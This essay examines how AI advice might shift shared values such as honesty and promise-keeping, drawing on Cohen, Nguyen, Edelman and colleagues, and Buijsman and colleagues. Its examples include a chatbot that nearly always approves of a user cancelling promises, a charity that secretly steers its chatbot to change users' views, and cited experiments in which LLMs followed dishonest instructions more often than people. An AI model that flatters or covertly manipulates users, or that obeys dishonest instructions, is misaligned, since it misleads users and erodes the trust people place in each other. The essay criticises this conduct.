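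Groups in which a third of the members were LLMs agreed 23 per cent less than groups of people alone, and groups that were half LLMs agreed 14 per cent less. So partial adoption of AI could weaken a common standard before wider adoption creates a new one. But describing a shape involves no moral conviction, and people might resist far more if the group were deciding whether to tell a dying man the truth. Chen and colleagues also used LLMs from a single family, a weaker model had much less influence, and only six people took part in a group that was 75 per cent AI. The experiment does show that measuring agreement from outside can miss whether people endorse what they agree on.

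### When the source changes its advice

Suppose all 100 car dealers in each of two towns say a seller should always mention an accident. The dealers in Ashton reached this view by arguing for a year with each other and with angry customers, while those in Burley each asked the same AI system. A survey would find the same average and the same spread in both towns. Their views would diverge when the company behind the AI released an update that advised mentioning an accident only if the buyer asks.

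| What happens | Ashton, where dealers reasoned together | Burley, where dealers asked the same AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reverses its advice | Most keep their view | They change together and go on agreeing |
| Two AI systems begin to give opposite advice | Most keep their view | They split according to the system they use |
| A new kind of case comes up and the AI is unavailable | Many apply the same reasons and reach similar answers | They fall back on their own habits and agree less |

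The averaging model gives the size of the change in Burley. If all its dealers start at 3 on the honesty scale and the AI moves to −1, they move to about 1.4 after ten rounds, without ever disagreeing with one another. If only half of them get the update, the two halves end up about 1.6 points apart, although no dealer has heard a new argument from another. The model gives no information about Ashton, because it includes positions but not the reasons for them.

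Burley's dealers may also have less reason to trust each other. In Ashton, each dealer has heard the others defend the rule and knows roughly when they would break it. A dealer in Burley knows what the AI recommends but has to guess whether the others follow it. So honesty about accidents could be equally common in both towns but a shared value only in Ashton.

The contrast between Ashton and Burley would be less sharp in real life. People who argue together also conform, and some of Ashton's dealers may have followed the loudest. A dealer in Burley may have asked the AI why she should mention accidents, found the reasons convincing and made them her own, as people do with a good teacher. She would then behave like someone from Ashton. The important difference is whether people have reasons they can use without the source, and they can depend on a person as much as on an AI. A congregation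 that trusts its priest's verdicts would also change its views together if he changed his, though other congregations would probably not change on the same day.

Researchers could test these predictions by asking sellers whether to disclose an accident at the top of an advertisement or in a separate report, both of which are honest. Some groups would discuss the choice and others would consult the same AI, until the level of agreement was the same in both kinds of group. The AI would then switch its recommendation, and the researchers would compare how many people in each kind of group changed their choice to match. They would also ask about a case that neither kind of group had considered, such as flood damage. If the groups that consulted the AI held their view as firmly as the others and agreed as often about flood damage, the source of their agreement would matter much less than the table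 suggests.

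## When is a change in values a loss, and what can be preserved?

If taking advice from AI weakened people's honesty, most of them would call it a loss. But societies have given up other values that few people now want back. Many eighteenth-century European gentlemen thought honour required them to answer an insult with a duel. In slave-owning societies, respect for property covered the ownership of people. A researcher who surveyed such a society in 1800 and again in 1900 would have reported every kind of value erosion, because fewer people professed the old standard, acted on it or expected others to.

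"Preserving shared values" can mean at least three things. A society can keep its present values, keep its members' ability to revise them, or keep several value systems able to coexist.

### Keeping the values people already have

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen was a left-wing political philosopher, and his conservatism is about valuable things, not party politics. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) quotes his example of someone who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks that anyone happy to do this values the old statue only for the beauty it holds, when they should care about the statue itself.

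Cohen wrote about things such as statues and colleges, but his argument extends fairly naturally to a community's way of life. Villagers who have kept their word for generations may have reason to value and keep that particular practice, even if a chatbot could persuade them to adopt a slightly better one.

The bias has a limit, which Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, expresses as a formula. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that the existing thing gets. People should accept the replacement only if

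y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose a town's rule about promises is worth 10, and an existing rule gets an extra weight of 3. A new rule worth 12 isn't enough of an improvement to justify a change, but one worth 14 is. If the town adopts the rule worth 12 by mistake, that rule then gets the extra 3. Moving to the rule worth 14 would now gain only 2, so the town should keep the rule it has, although it should have adopted the one worth 14 in the first place.

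This is a serious problem if AI is changing people's values, because the bias favors keeping whatever is in place, however it got there. Nebel illustrates the problem with All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen wanted to preserve. If the college became a Christian rock label, Cohen would surely want to reverse the change. But his principle gives a reason to keep the label, provided it has some value, and no reason to restore the college. Similarly, the principle gives a reason to resist a chatbot's influence on the town's view of promises, but once that view has changed, it gives a reason to keep the new one.

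Nebel also discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's alternative, that people have reason to preserve valuable things that they themselves value. This better explains why losing a familiar standard hurts, since nobody can be attached to a standard they have never lived by. But if AI changes what people are attached to, they lose this reason to protect the old standard.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that many cases like Cohen's can be explained without a special bias, because an old thing's history can be part of what makes it valuable. Standards can also gain value from their history. A rule about promises that everybody has known for centuries is useful partly because strangers can rely on each other to know it. A better rule would take years to gain that advantage, which is a good practical reason to be slow to replace a working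 standard.

Cohen's bias covers only what has value, so slavery is a weaker counterexample than it seems. McPherson likewise argues in *Existential Conservatism* that someone who wants to conserve what is good will seek reform when something threatens it. But people have to decide which of their values are good before they know which to conserve, and many people in 1800 got that badly wrong.

### Value lock-in

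If people preserve the content of their values too well, they also preserve their mistakes, which later generations may find very hard to revise. In the past, values often lost influence because children disagreed with their parents, officials refused to enforce a law, or a neighbouring society showed that people could live differently. An AI system has no children to disagree with it, and its owner can run copies of it in every court and school. If the slave-owning societies of 1800 could have handed their courts, newspapers and schools to AI systems trained on their own values, abolitionists would have had few judges or editors to persuade.

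Our generation is unlikely to be the first without serious moral errors. A society that adopts a better value ten years late loses ten years of its benefits, but a bad value that becomes locked in may do harm indefinitely.

Making a value hard to change can be right. Many constitutions ban slavery, and amending them usually takes more than a simple majority. But people can argue about such a clause and, with enough support, change it. Lock-in is worse because people who might object to a value never hear the arguments against it, or can no longer act on them.

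### Value capture

A value can also disappear while everyone still uses its name. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one form of this *value capture*. A person starts with a rich value, perhaps one they have not fully worked out, and enters a setting with a simplified version of it, often a number. They then start basing their decisions on the simplified version. For example, someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up walking on a sprained ankle to reach 10,000 steps.

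*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar substitution in the institutions around social media. A user wants meaningful connection, but the platform measures daily active users, advertisers see ad impressions, and investors see quarterly revenue. In schools, political pressure to raise test scores can keep voters and parents from discussing whether they want children to be creative or to become good citizens.

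Suppose a chain of car dealers uses an AI system to give each advertisement an honesty score, which is the percentage of the car's known faults that it mentions. One seller lists 19 trivial scratches, leaves out the accident and scores 95. If she knows she has tricked the system, she still has her old standard of honesty, though she has broken it. If she sincerely believes she was honest because she scored 95, the score has replaced her old standard. She would still say in a survey that she cares about honesty as much as ever. To detect the change, a researcher would have to ask her about a case in which the more honest advertisement gets the lower score.

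Metrics are useful because a buyer can compare 100 dealers by score in a minute but could not investigate them all. Nguyen objects that people who adopt an institution's metric as their own value stop adapting that value to their own lives. The seller might have worked out for herself that honesty means mentioning whatever a buyer would want to know. Adopting the score saves her that work, but the chain chose the score because it was easy to calculate.

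### Keeping the ability to revise values

Edelman and colleagues want to protect people's ability to change their values for good reasons. By *full-stack alignment* they mean designing AI systems and institutions together so that both serve what people value. They argue that this requires *thick models of value*, which represent how a value is connected to reasons, practices and other values. The following example, about a woman who keeps her promises, shows how such a model differs from the usual alternatives:

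- **A preference ranking** records that she turns up when she could have stayed at home. It does not show whether she does so out of loyalty or fear of embarrassment.
- **A written principle** such as "be reliable" leaves open what she should do when her child is ill.
- **A thick model** records that she considers whether the other person has planned their day around her promise, and that she does this because people need to be able to trust each other.

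The difference between a preference ranking and a thick model matters most when values change. In a preference ranking, a society's rejection of slavery looks like any other change of taste. With a thick model, a researcher could show that the rejection followed from more general moral principles, such as the equal dignity of all people. Edelman and colleagues draw on philosophers who suggest signs that a new value is an improvement. It may correct an error or omission in the old one, or be broad enough to settle a conflict between two others. For example, respect for the listener can explain when honesty should come before tact and when it shouldn't.

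This approach avoids lock-in because it leaves every value open to improvement, and it still gives people grounds to resist a change that came from pressure or manipulation. Its weakness is that people can easily mistake rationalisation for reflection. A man who has become unreliable may say that he used to overlook his own needs and has now corrected that, and a chatbot can give him this story in seconds. Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question how to distinguish genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation, and they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Their main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which the LLM interviewer may have influenced the values it recorded.

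Proponents compare thick models to a grammar, which constrains how people express values without choosing the values for them. But the approach is not entirely neutral, because it treats every value as open to improvement, and a believer who thinks God's commandments are beyond revision will not accept that. Protecting people's ability to revise their values also does not guarantee that any particular value survives, since a whole society could reflect carefully and still give up something that later generations will miss.

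### Keeping several value systems

If nobody can be sure which values are right, it may be wise not to depend on one set. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people learn which ways of life are good partly by seeing others try them. Variety also protects against losing a value altogether, because communities that abandon it can relearn it from one that still practises it. Suppose three communities each have a 20 per cent chance of abandoning a value that they will later want back. If they decide independently, the chance that all three abandon it is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If they all follow the same AI system's advice, the chance that all three abandon it could be as high as 20 per cent.

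*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) argues that AI developers should expect values to conflict and design systems that help people negotiate. In one example, planners draft a land-use plan, then revise it after residents, property developers and advocacy groups explain their needs and values. The groups can agree on where to build without agreeing on how much a park matters compared with new jobs.

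Groups can live together only if they share some values. They have to keep agreements and tolerate each other, much as the citizens in Rawls's overlapping consensus have to accept the same political principles. If AI advice weakened promise-keeping in all of them, they could not live together, however varied their other values were. Coexistence can also protect bad values. If outsiders leave a community alone, parents there may decide whom their daughters marry. The usual reply is that members must be free to leave, but a girl who has learned everything from her community's own AI tutor may not know of anywhere to go.

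### Was the change legitimate?

People can acquire a good value through trickery, and can lose one after fair argument. So we need to judge how a change came about separately from whether it was a loss. Three tests can show that the influence was illegitimate:

- **Disclosure:** the person would reject the change on learning what caused it.
- **Resistance:** the person could not have resisted the influence.
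- **Benefit:** the change serves whoever brought it about.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) supports a version of the resistance test. It argues that a change in values is authentic only if the person can become aware of it, because someone unaware of the change can't judge whether it fits their deepest commitments. The paper cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which an AI writing assistant favoured one side of a debate about social media. Only 10 per cent of participants who already agreed with the bias noticed it, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not.

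A hypothetical man called Sam used to think he had to keep a promise unless the other person released him or keeping it would do serious harm. For six weeks he has asked a chatbot about favours he regrets agreeing to, and it has nearly always told him he may cancel. He now thinks a promise binds him only as long as he feels comfortable with it. Sam uses the chatbot every day, and the company behind it earns more when users come back.

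To apply the disclosure test, someone shows Sam all 40 conversations and tells him that the chatbot supports almost everyone who wants to cancel. He may be horrified, or he may say that the chatbot was right. If he says it was right, he is judging its influence by the standard he got from it. Six weeks earlier, he might have rejected the same influence at once. The test would be fairer if he also heard the best case for his old view, perhaps from the friend who waited for him with a hired van.

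The resistance test is unclear for a different reason. Nobody threatened Sam, and he could have closed the app whenever he liked. But if he never noticed that the advice always went the same way, he had no reason to resist it.

The change looks suspicious on the benefit test, because people tend to return to chatbots that approve of what they do. But doctors and teachers also earn money by changing people's minds. Buijsman and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent or whether carelessness is enough. The company may have no opinion about promises and may simply not have checked how its chatbot was affecting them.

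The table applies the tests to Sam, assuming that he still agrees with the chatbot after seeing the conversations, and to three other cases.

| How the view of promises changed | Would reject it on learning the cause | Could not have resisted | Serves the influencer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot nearly always approves of Sam's cancelling | No | Unclear | Yes |
| A charity secretly instructs its chatbot to make users stricter about promises | Yes | Yes | No |
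| A paid adviser openly argues for a looser view, and the client thinks it over for a month | No | No | Yes |
| Parents teach a small child to keep promises | No | Yes | Partly |

Hardly anyone objects to what the parents or the adviser did, so a change is not wrong merely because the person could not resist it or because the influencer benefited. The charity's conduct is wrong even though it gains nothing and its users may become better friends. The disclosure test should therefore count most. If someone accepts a change after learning its cause, the other two tests still help us judge how far to trust that acceptance, and we should look more closely when the influence is hard to notice and also benefits the influencer.

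In Sam's case, this justifies showing him the pattern and the opposing arguments, but not secretly reprogramming the chatbot to restore his old view, which would repeat the charity's mistake.

All three tests concern only Sam, but his friends benefit most from his promises. If thousands of people change their minds as he did, promises will be worth less to everyone, including those who never use a chatbot. That could be a loss even if each change passed every test.

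### Designing advice that people can question

Most of the evidence for measures to protect values concerns how well people or AI models perform a task. Hardly any of it concerns what people value. The measures that Buijsman and colleagues propose for AI decision support are a good example:

- **Defeaters** are warnings that give users a reason to doubt the system's output. NarxCare, a system that predicts whether patients asking for opioids may be addicted, can be misled by painkillers that someone bought for a pet. A note that a vet prescribed them would correct this.
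- **Separate roles** let people and AI work independently, so that people keep practising. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system each checked for cancer, and either could refer the patient for further tests.
- **Training** means regularly doing the task without AI.
- **Positive friction** is a deliberate interruption that makes users stop and think.
- **Adaptive systems** adjust to the user's values, so that the user has less reason to adjust to theirs.

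The evidence is strongest for separate roles. The Swedish arrangement saved work and detected more cancers. In another study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, consultants' problem-solving was 23 per cent worse when an LLM wrote the first draft of a report than when they wrote it themselves. But both results concern performance. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that defeaters still lack empirical support and that friction needs more testing.

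A defeater for Sam would be hard to design, because no lab result or vet's prescription can show that advice about a promise is mistaken. Friction seems more promising. Before answering, the chatbot could remind him that he has asked about cancelling nine times, that it supported cancelling eight of those times, and that in May he said he kept promises even when it was inconvenient. Researchers could test this by showing the reminder to a random half of users, then asking both groups about new kinds of promises six months later. The reminder would also have drawbacks. The company would have to store a record of Sam's moral choices and views, and he might switch to a chatbot that doesn't give such reminders.

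If the system adapted to Sam's values, it would not pressure him towards someone else's. But a chatbot that always matches his present values never challenges them, and it may be hard to distinguish from one that flatters him. Buijsman and colleagues also warn that personalisation risks bias and loss of privacy.

No design will help much if people are penalised for using their own judgement. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises risk losing their licence, so a warning that the system may be wrong gives them little practical freedom to depart from its advice.

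### More than one model

Keeping a variety of AI models might preserve a variety of views. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether variety keeps the models themselves from deteriorating. They split a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, the copies generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, then divided it among the copies for the next round. They repeated this ten times and tracked *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text.

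A single model did best at first, because it had all the data. But groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten rounds. Groups of 16 started badly but improved. The advantage of variety was greater in larger models.

These results concern prediction, and the experiment did not involve anyone's values. The models differed only because they had learned from different random portions of the same text, whereas preserving a variety of values would require models that favour different standards. In the test with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all three shifted people's priorities in the same direction, so models from different companies may offer little variety of this kind. Training each model on a different portion of the text also gives it less data to learn from, and it initially performs worse.

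How many people use each model matters too. Hodel and West measure variety by the effective number of models,

D = exp(−Σ w ln w),

where w is each model's share. In their experiment all shares were equal, so four models counted as four. If we apply the formula to a market in which one model has 85 per cent of users and three others have 5 per cent each, D is only about 1.8. A government that wanted variety would therefore have to consider what people use as well as how many models exist.

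### Letting the public choose, and choose again

Companies currently make many of the choices about which values AI systems follow. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) proposes giving the public a say. Many automated systems already have a *human in the loop*, a person who can correct mistakes and take responsibility for them. This works when everyone agrees on the goal, such as landing a plane safely. But when a system affects society broadly, people first have to settle which values take priority and who bears the burdens. For example, driverless cars that protect their passengers no matter what may put pedestrians at greater risk.

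In Rahwan's proposal, the public and policymakers state what they expect, engineers translate those expectations into behaviour they can measure, and regulators check whether the system complies. Each step is difficult, partly because ethicists and lawyers don't always express their demands in a form engineers can use, and engineers don't always describe a system's behaviour in terms others can judge. Edelman and colleagues mention a public exercise that produced the principle "The AI should be fun", which does little to settle a conflict between two values.

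By 2017, Rahwan and his colleagues had collected over 30 million decisions about moral dilemmas for driverless cars. Researchers can therefore ask about trade-offs on a large scale, but the results show only what people chose in imaginary accidents. They do not show that public control keeps values from changing, or that people would accept the outcome when they lose. A majority could also impose its priorities on everyone else who uses the system.

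The public also has to renew its choice. Tzeng and Dignum argue that a fixed objective becomes outdated, for example when people begin to care more about the environment. They add that a system must be able to recognise temporary compromises. An employee who values openness may withhold information from a client during a negotiation because her manager tells her to. If developers treated every such compromise as a change in values, their systems would lower the standard whenever people were under pressure. Tzeng and Dignum do not test this position.

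Regular updating prevents AI from holding people to old values, but it can also remove a limit on how far their values drift. Suppose users reward lenient answers, so a chatbot starts out one point more lenient about promises than its average user, and each update restores that gap. Each year, users move a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's view. If the company never updates it, they move 0.65 points in ten years and 0.96 in thirty, and never more than one. If the company updates it every year, they move one point in ten years and three in thirty, and keep moving at the same rate.

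Rahwan identifies the underlying difficulty that technology and values change each other. He notes that smartphones were so useful that they changed what people accept as private. A public vote would not avoid this problem if AI had already shaped the voters' views. Updating values in response to open debate instead of records of use would help, as would comparing the views of heavy users with those of people who rarely consult AI. But public debate can take years, while companies change their systems every few months.

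### Decisions that only people make

A society can also reserve some decisions for humans. This keeps people practising judgement and leaves someone in place who can refuse to do wrong. The closest test involving values is the cheating experiments, in which human assistants refused dishonest instructions much more often than LLMs did. They measured honesty in small tasks and did not test whether reserving decisions for people strengthens their values over time.

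The decisions best left to people are those in which someone may need mercy or a chance to explain. A benefits office could require an officer to investigate before it claims any debt, which would have prevented many of the false debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Each case would take much longer, so the office would have to hire more staff or pursue fewer debts, and people who need a quick answer would wait longer. Some officers would also be prejudiced or inconsistent.

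To keep the officer's signature from becoming a formality, the office would have to give her time to read each file and ask her to write down her own view before she sees any recommendation. Some officers will consult a chatbot on their phones anyway. But if most follow the rule, researchers can also compare the views they write down with decisions people make with AI.
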